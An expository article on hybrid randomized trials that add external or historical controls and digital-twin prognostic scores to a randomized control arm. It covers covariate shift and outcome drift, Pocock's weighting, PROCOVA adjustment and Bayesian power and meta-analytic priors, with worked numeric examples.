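# Hybrid controlled trials: borrowing from external controls and digital twins while keeping a randomized control arm

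## Why trials randomize controls and how outside controls mislead

A hybrid controlled trial randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or a control treatment, then adds outside information to the control side. That information may come from earlier trials, disease registries or routine health records, or from a computer model that predicts how patients would have fared without the new treatment. The design falls between two older ones. A conventional randomized trial uses only its own control patients for comparison, while a single-arm trial gives every patient the new treatment and relies entirely on outside data for comparison. Hybrid trials could give more precise estimates with fewer control patients. But outside patients can differ from trial patients in ways nobody recorded, and statisticians have argued since the 1970s about how much weight to give them.

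### What a control arm estimates

A trial cannot observe how the treated patients would have fared on the control treatment, such as a placebo or the current standard of care, so it uses a control arm to estimate this. Patients may recover or decline on their own, or feel better because someone is looking after them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its draft guidance *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), says the purpose of clinical investigations is to distinguish a drug's effect from such influences. This is nearly impossible without controls. Pocock (1983), in *Clinical Trials*, describes 20 uncontrolled trials that gave the same drug in the same way to patients with advanced bowel cancer. The share of patients who responded ranged from 8% to 85%, and from 11% to 55% among the six larger trials. He thought the most likely single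 reason was that different investigators had selected different patients.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it doesn't depend on anything about the patient. Before it became standard, many trials gave the new treatment to every second patient, a method called alternation, and a doctor who knew whose turn was next could steer patients into one group or the other. Matthews (2026) describes a British trial of a pneumonia serum in which investigators deliberately put older patients in the control group to avoid wasting serum. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill reviewed that trial in 1933 and later designed the random allocation for the 1948 trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, mainly to prevent this kind of steering.

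Ronald Fisher, who worked on crop experiments in the 1920s, argued that random allocation also helps an experimenter deal with "the innumerable causes by which his data may be disturbed", including causes nobody has thought of. Chance can still leave one arm with sicker patients, but the standard error (the usual measure of how much an estimate varies by chance) already allows for such imbalances because they follow a known probability distribution.

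### Why sponsors and patients want fewer controls

Still, few people want to be in the control arm. Patients with a life-threatening disease and few options are less likely to consent when they have a high chance of being assigned to it, and more likely to drop out if they are, according to *Hybrid-control arm construction using historical trial data*, a study of a colorectal cancer trial. Eligibility rules that require a particular biomarker shrink the pool of candidates further, even in common cancers. Other obstacles are the cost of running trials, long follow-up, and ethical unease about giving a placebo to someone whose illness is severe or progressing quickly (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026, *Externally Controlled Trials*).

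Rarity is the most common argument for using outside controls, and perhaps the most overused. Pocock pointed to Wilms' tumour, a rare childhood kidney cancer that was studied in a randomized trial through a national effort in the United States. Still, having only a few dozen eligible patients a year strictly limits what a randomized trial can show, and every patient in the control arm is one fewer on the new treatment.

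External controls, patients who received the control treatment outside the trial, are therefore appealing. A hybrid trial adds them to its randomized controls, the trial patients assigned to the control treatment by chance. Hybrid trials often randomize more patients to the new treatment than to control. The simulation study *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* examines ratios of 2:1 and 3:1.

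Computer models can also supply control information. In this literature, a digital twin is a model's prediction of how a trial patient would fare on the control treatment, based on that patient's data from before treatment. A prediction reduced to one number is called a prognostic score. AI-generated controls go further, using artificial patient records or predicted outcomes in place of control patients. The source of the data still matters for all of these methods. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (Yang, Gamalo and Fu, 2025) points out that an artificial cohort that replaces a control arm must be comparable with the trial's patients, just as a real one must, and that this requirement extends to its training data.

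### Covariate shift and outcome drift

Outside patients can mislead in two ways, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

Covariate shift is a difference in measured baseline characteristics between the trial's patients and the external controls. Suppose that under the control treatment, patients with mild disease average 55 points on an outcome scale and patients with severe disease average 45. If half the trial's patients have severe disease, its control mean should be 50. If 70% of the external controls have severe disease, their mean is 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 45 = 48, which is 2 points worse. An analyst who knows each patient's severity can reweight the external controls to match the trial's half-and-half mix and recover the mean of 50.

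Outcome drift is a difference in outcomes between trial controls and external controls with the same measured characteristics. Suppose the external patients with mild disease average 53 instead of 55, and those with severe disease average 43 instead of 45. Reweighting to the half-and-half mix now gives 48 instead of 50, and further reweighting on severity can't correct this because the 2-point gap exists within each severity group.

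The assumption that there is no drift is called exchangeability. Zhu and colleagues write it as E[Y(0) | X, trial] = E[Y(0) | X, external], where Y(0) is a patient's outcome under the control treatment and X is the patient's measured characteristics. This means that among patients with the same measured characteristics, the average control outcome is the same inside and outside the trial.

Pocock describes a prostate cancer trial that found no survival difference between placebo and oestrogen. Yet patients on oestrogen in the second two and a half years lived significantly longer than patients on placebo in the first two and a half, so anyone using the early placebo group as historical controls would have concluded that oestrogen prolonged survival. The protocol had not changed, but the early recruits were older and frailer. This was covariate shift in its most benign form, because adjusting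 for age and general fitness removed the difference.

That rescue worked because somebody had recorded age and fitness. The causes of drift are mostly things that a baseline form does not capture:

- Calendar time. Supportive care improves while the control treatment stays the same. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, give stem cell transplantation as a case where steady refinement lowered mortality. Diseases change as well: influenza and HIV evolve, and bacteria become resistant.
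- Care setting. Patients in a clinical trial tend to do better than similar patients in ordinary care, and hospitals differ in whom they attract. Even "placebo" can mean different things, since protocols differ in which other medicines and rescue therapies they allow.
- Outcome measurement. Tests become more sensitive and definitions of response move. In cancer trials the treating investigator and an independent reviewer often disagree about when a tumour has progressed.
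- Unmeasured prognosis. Doctors may enter only those patients who seem to them able to benefit, on impressions that never reach the database. For some diseases nobody yet knows all the factors that matter.
- Misaligned start of follow-up. Doctors used to diagnose some genetic disorders from symptoms and now find them earlier with a genetic test. As the FDA notes, historical controls will then have shorter times from diagnosis to death than treated patients, even if the drug does nothing for survival. A related error arises when one study makes patients stop their old treatment for some weeks before entry and the other does not, because the first study then contains only people who survived the wait.

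Nothing in a single-arm trial exposes drift. Imagine that treated patients score 5 points higher than carefully matched external controls. A 5-point benefit would produce that gap. So would a 3-point benefit with 2 points of drift, or a useless drug with 5 points of drift. Every treated patient is in the trial and every control is outside it, so treatment and source are perfectly confounded. Randomized controls break the tie, because they share a source with the treated patients and a treatment with the external controls. If they differ from the external controls after adjustment, the difference is drift, give or take chance. (How much "give or take chance" conceals when the control arm is small is a serious matter, and critics of hybrid trials press it hard.)

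### How far outside controls have been off

The classic warning concerns anticoagulant drugs after a heart attack. Non-randomized studies from the 1950s and 1960s, taken together, suggested that the drugs prevented 53% of deaths. Later randomized trials put the figure at 20% (Gore 1981, *Assessing Clinical Trials*).

A more systematic check comes from childhood cancer. In *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014) collected 48 randomized comparisons and looked up the control outcome that planners had assumed when calculating the sample size. They reasoned that a historically controlled study would have used the past data behind that assumption as its comparator. The randomized controls did better than assumed in 34 of 47 cases and worse in 12. On average they did 3.8 percentage points better, so past data would have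 overstated the new treatments' benefit. The median advantage of the new treatment was 2.0 points against the randomized controls and 6.5 against the assumed outcomes.

A planning assumption is cruder than a matched set of patient records, so these numbers mix covariate shift with drift and probably overstate the error in a careful modern analysis. The spread is harder to dismiss. Individual discrepancies ranged from 23 points worse to 34 points better, so subtracting the average of 3.8 points from each historical comparison would have corrected almost none of them.

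### Pocock's proposal

Stuart Pocock, a British statistician, proposed in 1976 that trials should use both kinds of control: randomize some patients to the control treatment, add suitable historical controls in the analysis, and give the randomized ones more weight. He attached six conditions, which Hatswell and colleagues reprint. In outline:

1. The historical patients received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one the randomized controls receive.
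2. They took part in a recent clinical study with the same eligibility requirements.
3. Both studies evaluated treatment by the same methods.
4. Important patient characteristics have comparable distributions in the two groups.
5. The same organization ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators.
6. Nothing else suggests that results should differ. Faster recruitment to the new trial, for instance, might mean that investigators were less enthusiastic about the old one and selected patients differently.

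Only the fourth is directly about covariate shift. The rest are mostly meant to rule out drift by design, because nobody can adjust for it.

Pocock also worked out how many controls to randomize. He treated the bias of the historical controls as a random quantity with mean zero and variance σ². If outcomes vary between patients with variance τ², then H historical controls estimate the trial's control mean with variance τ²/H + σ². A group of H/(1 + Hσ²/τ²) randomized controls would do equally well, so that is what the historical group is worth. Precision is greatest when the treated patients equal the randomized controls plus this worth, and with N new patients to divide up, the number to randomize to control is

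R = ½ [N − H/(1 + Hσ²/τ²)].

Suppose a trial has 300 new patients, 300 historical controls and an outcome with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the historical controls are certain to be unbiased, they count in full and R, the number of new patients assigned to control, is zero. If their bias has a standard deviation of 2 points, all 300 provide only as much information as about 23 randomized patients, and R is 138, slightly below the 150 in an ordinary trial. With that bias, even an unlimited number of historical controls could not provide more information than τ²/σ² = 25 randomized patients, where τ² is the outcome variance and σ² is the bias variance.

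The same reasoning explains why outside data are easier to justify in small trials. Paul Meier showed in 1975 that giving all N patients the new treatment and using only historical controls beats an evenly split randomized trial when σ² is below 3τ²/N − τ²/H. With the numbers above, the typical bias, σ, must stay under 0.8 points with 300 new patients but may reach 3.1 with 30. Both formulas require a value for σ, and Pocock conceded that there is no simple way to determine it.

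He tried to estimate how large the bias might be. In three American cancer research groups, he identified 19 cases where two consecutive trials had used the same treatment, which is about as close to his own conditions as real data are likely to come. The change in death rate between the two trials ranged from −46% to +24%, and in four cases it was significant at the 2% level. Chance alone would produce about 0.4 such cases. Covariate shift may explain some of the changes, but the results suggest that historical controls can satisfy most of a sensible checklist and still be misleading.

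### An example trial

We will use a made-up trial as an example throughout. It has 200 treated patients and 100 randomized controls, and 300 external controls are available. The outcome is a score with a standard deviation of 10 points, and higher scores are better. The drug's true effect is either 0 or 3 points. Adjustment has already removed any covariate shift. If there is drift, it lowers the external controls' average score by 2 points.

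The type I error rate, or false positive rate, is the probability of declaring an effect when there is none. Power is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. The trial uses a one-sided 2.5% test, so declaring an effect requires an estimated difference of more than 1.96 standard errors.

With the randomized controls alone, the standard error is √(10²/200 + 10²/100) = √1.5 = 1.22 points, so the estimate must exceed 2.40 points to be statistically significant. A drug with no effect would exceed that threshold 2.5% of the time. If the drug's true effect is 3 points, the threshold is 0.49 standard errors below it, so the trial has 69% power and would miss the effect nearly one time in three.

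If all 400 controls are pooled and there is no drift, the standard error falls to √(10²/200 + 10²/400) = √0.75 = 0.87. The significance threshold drops to 1.70, which is 1.50 standard errors below the assumed effect of 3, and power rises to 93%. The false positive rate stays at 2.5%. Pooling is attractive because the sponsor would otherwise have to recruit and randomize another 300 control patients to get the same result.

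External patients make up three quarters of the pooled controls, so the 2-point drift lowers the control mean by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points and raises every estimate of the drug's effect by the same amount. The standard error is still 0.87 and the significance threshold still 1.70, since neither depends on drift. A drug with no effect now has an average estimate of 1.5, so chance has to add only 0.2 points, or 0.23 standard errors, to reach the threshold. This happens 41% of the time.

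Two points is a fifth of a standard deviation, a drift that few clinicians would notice. Adding more external controls with the same drift increases the false positive rate. With an unlimited supply, the bias approaches the full 2 points, the standard error falls to 0.71, and the false positive rate rises to about 81%. Drift in the opposite direction reduces power. If the external controls did 2 points better than the randomized ones, a real 3-point effect would look like 1.5, and the pooled analysis would detect it 41% of the time, compared with 69% for the trial without external controls.

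Published simulations show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates*, a study of survival trials, the type I error rate rose from 10.2% to 19.4% as the analysis gave more weight to historical controls with worse survival than the new ones. Hatswell and colleagues accept plain pooling only when the historical and current controls come from essentially the same study, which they say is rare.

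There are broadly four positions on what to do instead:

- Use outside data only to predict outcomes, so that a prognostic score enters the analysis as a baseline covariate and the comparison itself stays between randomized patients.
- Let external controls count towards the control outcome at a Bayesian discount, often through dynamic borrowing, in which the discount grows as they disagree with the randomized controls.
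- Use the randomized controls to test the external ones, then drop those that do not fit or estimate their bias and subtract it.
- Replace the randomized control arm altogether, with external patients or with AI-generated controls.

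## The case for using outside data only to predict outcomes

The most restrictive of the four positions uses external controls only to train a prediction model. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020) formally set out this approach in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*. They worked at Unlearn.AI, a San Francisco company that makes digital twins of trial patients. They object that most other uses of historical data raise power by giving up strict control of the false positive rate. In the example trial, pooling external controls that had drifted raised that rate to 41%.

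Unlearn takes the same position in its work on randomized trials. Its co-founder Jon Walsh told TechTarget that twins do not replace patients in these trials but act as prognostic covariates, meaning baseline variables that help predict the outcome. In *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026), Jingyuan Yang of the drug company AbbVie sorts the uses of digital twins into five levels by how much of a trial's data a model generates. Prognostic adjustment is the lowest level, because the model supplies one number per patient and every outcome is still observed. A separate group, Yang and colleagues, points out that when outside data only add a covariate, randomization is enough to identify the drug's effect without assuming exchangeability.

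This approach uses outside data only to predict how outcomes differ between patients. External records may show that patients with severe disease score about 10 points lower than patients with mild disease, and that pattern probably holds in the trial too. But each group's average score tends to differ between the records and the trial, so it has to be estimated from the randomized controls.

Trials have long adjusted for summaries such as the Framingham risk score, which was developed from a large community study and combines several measurements into one prediction of heart disease. Schuler and colleagues present their method as a formal version of this practice.

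### Train, freeze, score, adjust

The method's usual name is PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment. It has four main steps.

1. Train a model on external controls to predict a patient's outcome under the control treatment from baseline data. Any kind of model will do. Schuler and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
2. Freeze the model before anyone looks at the trial's outcomes, and name its prediction as a covariate in the analysis plan.
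3. Score every trial patient, treated or control, using baseline data only.
4. Fit a regression to the trial's patients with the score as one of the covariates.

In the notation of Jingyuan Yang, the regression is

Y = β₀ + τT + β₁S + γX + ε,

where Y is the outcome, T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for controls, S is the prognostic score, X stands for any other baseline covariates and ε is what remains unexplained. The coefficient τ is the estimated effect of the drug. In the example trial, the analyst would fit this to 300 patients, not 600, because no external control appears in it.

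The score must use only baseline data. Suppose it included a blood test from week 4 and the drug improved that test. Treated patients would then have better scores because of the drug, and adjusting for the score would subtract part of the drug's effect. Schuler and colleagues also assume that the training data and the trial are independent, which rules out training on data from patients who later enrol in the trial.

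They recommend adding interaction terms, the products of treatment and each covariate, so that the score can have a different slope in each arm. Without these terms, adjusting for a covariate can occasionally make the estimate less precise when the drug works better for some patients than others and the arms are unequal in size, as they are in the example trial. The terms made little difference in their simulations and reanalysis.

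Later papers extend the method to other kinds of outcome. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) covers yes-or-no outcomes. In that paper, a digital twin is a probability distribution for the patient's outcome under control, and the prognostic score is its mean. *Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins* (2024) covers outcomes measured at several visits. A Bayesian version of PROCOVA uses external data to form a prior for the regression, so it belongs with the borrowing methods.

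### Why a biased twin cancels out

An equivalent way to write the adjustment makes its protection against drift easier to see. Let m(X) be the model's prediction for a patient with baseline data X. The estimated control mean is

(average of m(X) over all trial patients) + (average of Y − m(X) over the randomized controls).

The first part is the model's prediction for the whole trial under the control treatment. The second part is the model's average error among patients whose control outcomes are known, and adding it corrects the prediction.

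Suppose the true control mean is 50, but the external controls have drifted and the model's predictions for the 300 trial patients average only 48. Suppose also that, by chance, slightly healthier patients landed in the control arm. Their predictions average 48.6 and their actual outcomes average 50.6. The plain control mean is therefore 0.6 points too high. The adjusted estimate is 48 + (50.6 − 48.6) = 50, which removes both the chance imbalance and the model's bias. If the model had been 20 points too low, the calculation would be 30 + (50.6 − 30.6), which is still 50. (Real data also contain variation that no baseline measurement predicts, so the correction would not be exact.)

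The errors need not be the same for everyone. A model might predict well for young patients and badly for old ones. Random assignment gives the control arm the same expected mix of patients as the trial as a whole, so m(X) has the same expected average in both. It enters the formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and whatever function it is, it drops out:

E[m(X)] + E[Y(0)] − E[m(X)] = E[Y(0)].

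In *Robust integration of external control data in randomized trials*, Karlsson, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version that also allows the chance of assignment to depend on a patient's characteristics, provided the investigators know that chance. They call estimators of this kind "randomization-aware". If an analyst replaced the twin with the last digit of each patient's phone number, the test would still keep its 2.5% false positive rate, at least in a reasonably large trial, but the digit would not explain any of the variation in outcomes.

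### How much precision a prediction buys

The same formula, with treated patients in place of controls, gives the mean outcome under treatment. Both estimates include the average prediction over all trial patients, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The estimated effect is the average prediction error among treated patients minus the average prediction error among controls. If treated patients score on average 3 points above their predictions and controls score 1 point above theirs, the estimated effect is 2 points.

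What matters for precision, then, is how much the prediction errors vary, not how much the outcomes do. The regression multiplies the score by a slope b, which it estimates from the trial. If outcomes have standard deviation σ, scores have standard deviation s and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of Y − bS is

σ² − 2bρσs + b²s².

This variance is smallest when b = ρσ/s, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²). Here ρ² is the model's R², the share of the outcome's variance that the score explains. If the score predicts about equally well in both arms, adjustment therefore multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − R².

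With an R² of 0.25, the example trial's outcome variance of 100 falls to a residual variance of 75, and the standard error falls from 1.22 to √(75/200 + 75/100) = 1.06. The estimate now has to exceed 2.08 points to be statistically significant. Power against a true effect of 3 points rises from 69% to 81%, while the false positive rate stays at 2.5%. An unadjusted trial would need 400 patients to reach the same power.

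Drift doesn't change these numbers. If the external controls did 2 points worse than they should have, every trial patient's predicted score is 2 points lower in both arms, and the difference between arms is unaffected. Drift that altered which patients do well would lower the R², and therefore the power, but it would not create false positives.

The required sample size also scales with 1 − R². Schuler and colleagues cite "folk wisdom among biostatisticians" that a good prognostic model has an R² between 0.1 and 0.3, so they expect trials to need 10% to 30% fewer patients. In the example trial, an R² in that range gives power between 73% and 83%. The reduction in sample size equals the square of the correlation, so mediocre models help very little. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of patients by 25%, while a correlation of 0.25 reduces it by only 6%.

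### Calibrating a twin to the trial

Wrong predictions can still reduce power if the analyst subtracts them from the outcomes without rescaling them. Suppose a twin trained on health records ranks patients correctly but exaggerates the differences between them threefold. In the example trial, the predictable part of the outcome has a variance of 25 and the unpredictable part 75. Subtracting the exaggerated predictions leaves a variance of 2² × 25 + 75 = 175, compared with 100 without adjustment, and power drops to 46%. The regression avoids this by estimating a slope of about one third, which shrinks the predictions to the right scale and restores power to 81%.

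The average error among the randomized controls corrects the twin's predictions when they are too high or too low on average. The slope, also estimated from the trial's own patients, corrects predictions that are too spread out or too compressed, but neither correction can fix a twin that ranks patients wrongly.

Routine health records often measure a different outcome from the one a trial uses. Schuler and colleagues tested a similar mismatch with data from a trial of DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid, in Alzheimer's disease. They trained a model to predict a cognitive score, then used its predictions to adjust a different outcome, a scale of daily living. The 95% confidence interval narrowed from ±2.58 with ordinary baseline covariates to ±2.56. It did not narrow for a third outcome, a clinical dementia rating. Jingyuan Yang warns that a large historical database can shrink substantially once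 analysts exclude records that are out of date or irrelevant to the new trial, and recommends checking a model's calibration in several populations.

Karlsson and colleagues also use the trial's own data to choose the prediction model. They fit the model to randomized and external controls together, giving more weight to people whose characteristics resemble those of trial participants. The external controls may come from earlier trials or routine practice. They then choose the version that would make the trial's estimate most precise if exchangeability held. If it doesn't hold, the estimate is still consistent, meaning it converges on the true effect as the trial grows, but it can be less precise than one that ignores the external data.

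To guard against that loss, they combine the two:

combined estimate = λ × (estimate using external data) + (1 − λ) × (trial-only estimate).

Both components estimate the same true effect, so any weight λ gives a consistent estimate, and the analyst can safely choose the weight that gives the smallest estimated variance. In large samples, the combined estimate is at least as precise as the better component. In ordinary dynamic borrowing, by contrast, one of the two components may be biased, and a badly chosen weight carries that bias into the combined estimate.

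They tested the method on two placebo-controlled trials of paliperidone, an antipsychotic drug, in schizophrenia. The main trial had 97 treated patients and 91 randomized controls, and the other supplied 111 placebo patients as external controls. The outcome was a symptom score at six weeks, where lower is better. The combined estimator gave the version using external data a weight of only 0.064. It estimated a drop of 7.7 points with a standard error of 2.894, compared with 2.896 for the trial alone.

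That is practically no gain. Pooling the external controls reduced the standard error to 2.460, but it also moved the estimated drop from 7.8 points to 9.6. Karlsson and colleagues conclude that the two placebo groups were incompatible, though with standard errors this large, chance could also explain the gap. The main advantage of their estimator is that researchers can use it without knowing which explanation is right.

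### The AWARE reanalysis

The best-known test of PROCOVA on real data used AWARE, a trial of the antibody tilavonemab in early Alzheimer's disease. The trial randomized 453 patients equally to placebo or one of three doses and followed them for 96 weeks. After it ended, AbbVie and Unlearn used a model trained on data from 6,736 people in earlier trials and observational studies to generate a digital twin for each patient. According to Yang and colleagues, adjusting for the twins' predictions reduced the residual variance of the cognitive and functional outcomes at week 96 by 9% to 15%, which would allow a similar reduction in sample size.

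The companies were more cautious in their own conference abstract. In *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology*, Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025) reported correlations between predictions and outcomes of 0.360 on a clinical dementia rating and 0.305 on a cognitive scale. Squaring these gives R² values of 0.13 and 0.09. They found that residual variance fell by about 11% and estimated that 5% to 10% fewer patients would be needed overall. Steve Herne, Unlearn's chief executive, later put the reduction in patients at 13%. In the example trial, an R² of 0.11 would raise power from 69% to 74%.

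These are respectable gains for a change that adds no patients. But the analysis was retrospective, and a sponsor planning a trial must choose a sample size before knowing how well the twins will predict outcomes. If the sponsor enrols 15% fewer patients and the model's R² turns out to be 0.05, the trial will be underpowered. Jingyuan Yang says the AWARE figures show potential but are no guarantee for a future trial.

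### How much of the gain comes from outside data?

Wang and colleagues compared PROCOVA with an unadjusted analysis. Ordinary covariate adjustment is the fairer comparison, because the trial's statisticians already have most of the baseline data that go into a twin and could adjust for them without any external patients. The outside data often contribute much less when compared with that adjustment.

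Schuler and colleagues reanalyzed the DHA trial, which had 238 treated patients and 164 controls, using a prognostic score trained on data from 6,919 people with early-stage Alzheimer's disease. For the main cognitive outcome, the 95% confidence interval was ±2.02 points without adjustment, ±1.72 after adjustment for 37 baseline covariates, and ±1.69 after adding the prognostic score. The covariates alone reduced the variance by about 27%, and adding the score brought the reduction to about 30%.

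Their sample-size calculation for the same trial raises a similar doubt. They assumed the score had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, which reduced the number of patients needed from 402 to 321, or by 20%. But one part of the baseline cognitive test had a correlation of 0.39 on its own. By the same 1 − R² rule, adjusting for it alone would have reduced the sample size by about 15%.

Simulations show when the score does improve the estimate. Schuler and colleagues trained a random forest on 10,000 simulated external controls and applied it to trials of 500 patients, repeating this 10,000 times for each situation. The table gives the average squared error of the estimated effect, so lower is better.

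| Situation | No adjustment | Baseline covariates | Covariates and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved relationship between baseline data and outcome | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| Straight-line relationship | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Drug effect varies between patients | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| Training data record a different outcome | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Training patients differ at baseline | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

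The threefold improvement in the first row occurs because the outcome is related to the square of the sum of ten baseline measurements, which a linear regression on those measurements can't capture. When the relationship is linear, the regression already captures it fully, so the score adds nothing. In the last row, the external patients cover only half of each measurement's range in the trial, so the model has to extrapolate for many trial patients. Using its score then helps almost not at all, but does no harm.

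A large trial can also learn curved relationships from its own patients. In *Beyond Exchangeability*, Shan, Tu and colleagues (2026) simulated a trial of 500 patients with 1,000 external controls and one baseline covariate. Using the external controls only to build the prediction model left the estimate unbiased at every level of drift, but reduced its variance by at most about 2% compared with an efficient analysis of the trial alone. Without drift, a method that assumed exchangeability cut the variance by a third.

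Schuler and colleagues prove that if the drug has the same effect on everyone and the prediction model is perfect, no other reasonable estimator using the same baseline data has lower variance in large samples than one that adjusts for the model's predictions. An efficient trial-only analysis approaches the same minimum variance as the trial grows, because the relationship between baseline data and outcomes can be estimated more accurately from the trial's own patients. External data can bring a smaller trial closer to that minimum but can't lower it. This fits the simulations by Karlsson and colleagues, in which the largest reductions in variance came in trials of 50 patients, not 200. However, the large-sample guarantees are weakest in very small trials, and Karlsson and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals can be unreliable there.

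The gains also probably don't require sophisticated AI. *A digital twin methodology using real patient data for sample size reduction* describes a competing approach that finds real people in an existing database who resemble each trial participant and uses them to predict that participant's cognitive decline. It then applies prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form adds the average error to the average prediction. According to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, an independent nearest-neighbour method of this kind reduced the number of patients needed by about as much as sponsors' reanalyses did, 9% to 15%. The review attributes these reductions to prognostic statistics, not to how realistically a generative model can simulate a patient.

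Supporters of PROCOVA can reasonably reply that few trials adjust for 37 covariates, and small ones can't do so reliably, whereas a single score can condense all of them. The final analysis is still an ordinary regression, which trialists and regulators already understand. A specialist team can build the model without seeing the trial's data, and the trial's statisticians never need access to the historical records.

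Still, this method gives up most of the precision that good external controls can add. Pooling drift-free external controls halved the variance in the example trial. A prognostic score would need an R² of 0.50 to match that, well above the range Schuler and colleagues expect from a good model.

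## The case for Bayesian borrowing with a discount

Supporters of Bayesian borrowing consider it wasteful to train a prediction model on past control patients and then ignore how well those patients did on average. The patients had the same disease and took the same control treatment, so their outcomes are evidence about the new trial's controls, though weaker evidence than randomized patients provide. Trial planners already use such evidence when they choose a sample size based on the control outcomes in earlier studies. A conventional analysis then leaves those studies out, so more patients must take a placebo to provide much the same information again.

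*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) argues that replacing part of the control group with historical information makes trials smaller, shorter and more ethical. Borrowing risks some bias from drift, which analysts limit by counting each external patient as less than one randomized patient.

### What a prior is worth

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst knows about some quantity before the trial. Bayes' theorem combines it with the trial's data to give a posterior, the updated distribution:

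posterior ∝ prior × likelihood.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the quantity being estimated. In a hybrid trial, that quantity is usually θ, the average outcome of the trial's patients under the control treatment. The external controls supply the prior, and the randomized controls supply the likelihood. The treated arm normally gets a vague prior, so wide that it barely affects the estimate.

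When outcomes follow a normal distribution, this amounts to counting patients. If the prior carries as much information as m patients, and the trial has n randomized controls, then

posterior mean = (m × external mean + n × randomized mean) / (m + n).

The number m is the prior's effective sample size. In the example trial it equals 100/V, where V is the prior's variance, because the outcome variance is 100. Suppose the randomized controls average 50 points and the external controls average 48. The estimated control mean is 48.5 if all 300 external controls count in full (m = 300) and 50 if they are ignored (m = 0). Most of the disagreement among people who favor borrowing is about how to choose m between 0 and 300.

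The analyst declares an effect when the posterior probability that the drug works exceeds 97.5%. Without borrowing, this rule is the same as the one-sided 2.5% test.

### A fixed discount: the power prior

The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, raises the likelihood of the external data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

p(θ | external data) ∝ L(external data | θ)^a₀ × p₀(θ),

where p₀ is a vague prior. With normal outcomes, a₀ simply multiplies the number of external patients, so a weight of 0.5 makes the 300 external controls count as 150.

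External controls then make up 150 of the 250 effective controls, or 60%. The posterior standard deviation of the drug's effect is √(100/200 + 100/250) = 0.95, so the estimate must exceed 1.86 points. The estimate's true standard error is smaller, at √(0.5 + 0.4² × 1 + 0.6² × 0.33) = 0.88, because the 150 effective external controls come from 300 real patients. Without drift, the estimate for a useless drug therefore exceeds the threshold only 1.8% of the time, and power against a 3-point effect is 90%. Drift in the external controls raises every estimate by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, which increases the false positive rate to 23%.

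The same calculation for other weights gives:

| Weight a₀ | External controls count as | Power, no drift | False positives, no drift | False positives, with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 77% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 75 | 85% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 90% | 1.8% | 23% |
| 1 | 300 | 93% | 2.5% | 41% |

Halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 lowers power by 3 points and nearly halves the false positive rate under drift, but the resulting 23% is still far too high for a trial meant to support approval. A weight of 0.1 brings the rate down to about 5%, but the gain in power is then no larger than that from a prognostic score with an R² of about 0.18, which would add no false positives from drift.

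The power prior's main weakness is that nobody knows the right a₀ in advance. The natural Bayesian response is to give a₀ its own prior and estimate it from the data. Zhu and colleagues report that this adapts poorly, especially when the two control groups agree, because the data contain very little information about a₀. In the example trial, suppose every value of a₀ starts out equally likely, so that its average is 0.5, and the external and randomized controls turn out to have identical means. The average then rises to only 0.56, and it could not exceed 0.6 however many patients the two groups contained.

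### Estimating how much studies differ

The commensurate prior models the drift itself. It allows the trial's control mean θ to differ from the external population's mean, θ_ext:

θ ~ Normal(θ_ext, η),

where η is the variance of the difference between the two sources. A small η pulls the two means together, and a large one leaves them almost independent. If the analyst knew η, the prior's variance in the example trial would be 100/300 + η. A typical drift of 2 points, so η = 4, makes the 300 external controls worth 23 patients, exactly as in Pocock's formula. A typical drift of 1 point makes them worth 75, and half a point makes them worth 171.

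This also helps interpret the power prior. A weight of 0.5 is equivalent to assuming that drift has a standard deviation of 0.58 points. An analyst who chooses 0.5 because it seems like a cautious compromise is therefore assuming that a 2-point drift is a 3.5-standard-deviation event.

η is very hard to estimate with one external dataset because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, the information about it depends on the number of datasets, not the number of patients. One trial and one external source provide a single difference between two means. Suppose this difference is 2 points and both groups are so large that sampling error is negligible. A 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of drift still runs from 0.9 to 64 points, because a single draw gives almost no information about the spread of a distribution. In practice, the analyst's prior for η determines how much to borrow.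 Splitting one large dataset into several does not solve this, since the parts tend to resemble each other more than separate studies would.

With several earlier trials the analyst can at least see how much control outcomes have varied. The meta-analytic predictive (MAP) prior, which Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed in 2010, treats each trial's true control mean as a draw from a common distribution:

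θ₁, …, θ_K, θ_new ~ Normal(μ, η).

A meta-analysis of the K earlier trials estimates μ and η, and the MAP prior is the resulting prediction for the new trial. Suppose the 300 external controls came from six trials of 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 1 point between trials. Each trial's observed mean then has variance 1 + 100/50 = 3, so μ has variance 3/6 = 0.5. The new trial adds its own deviation, with variance 1. The prior's total variance is 1.5, and it is worth 67 patients. (A full analysis would also include uncertainty about η, which lowers the number.)

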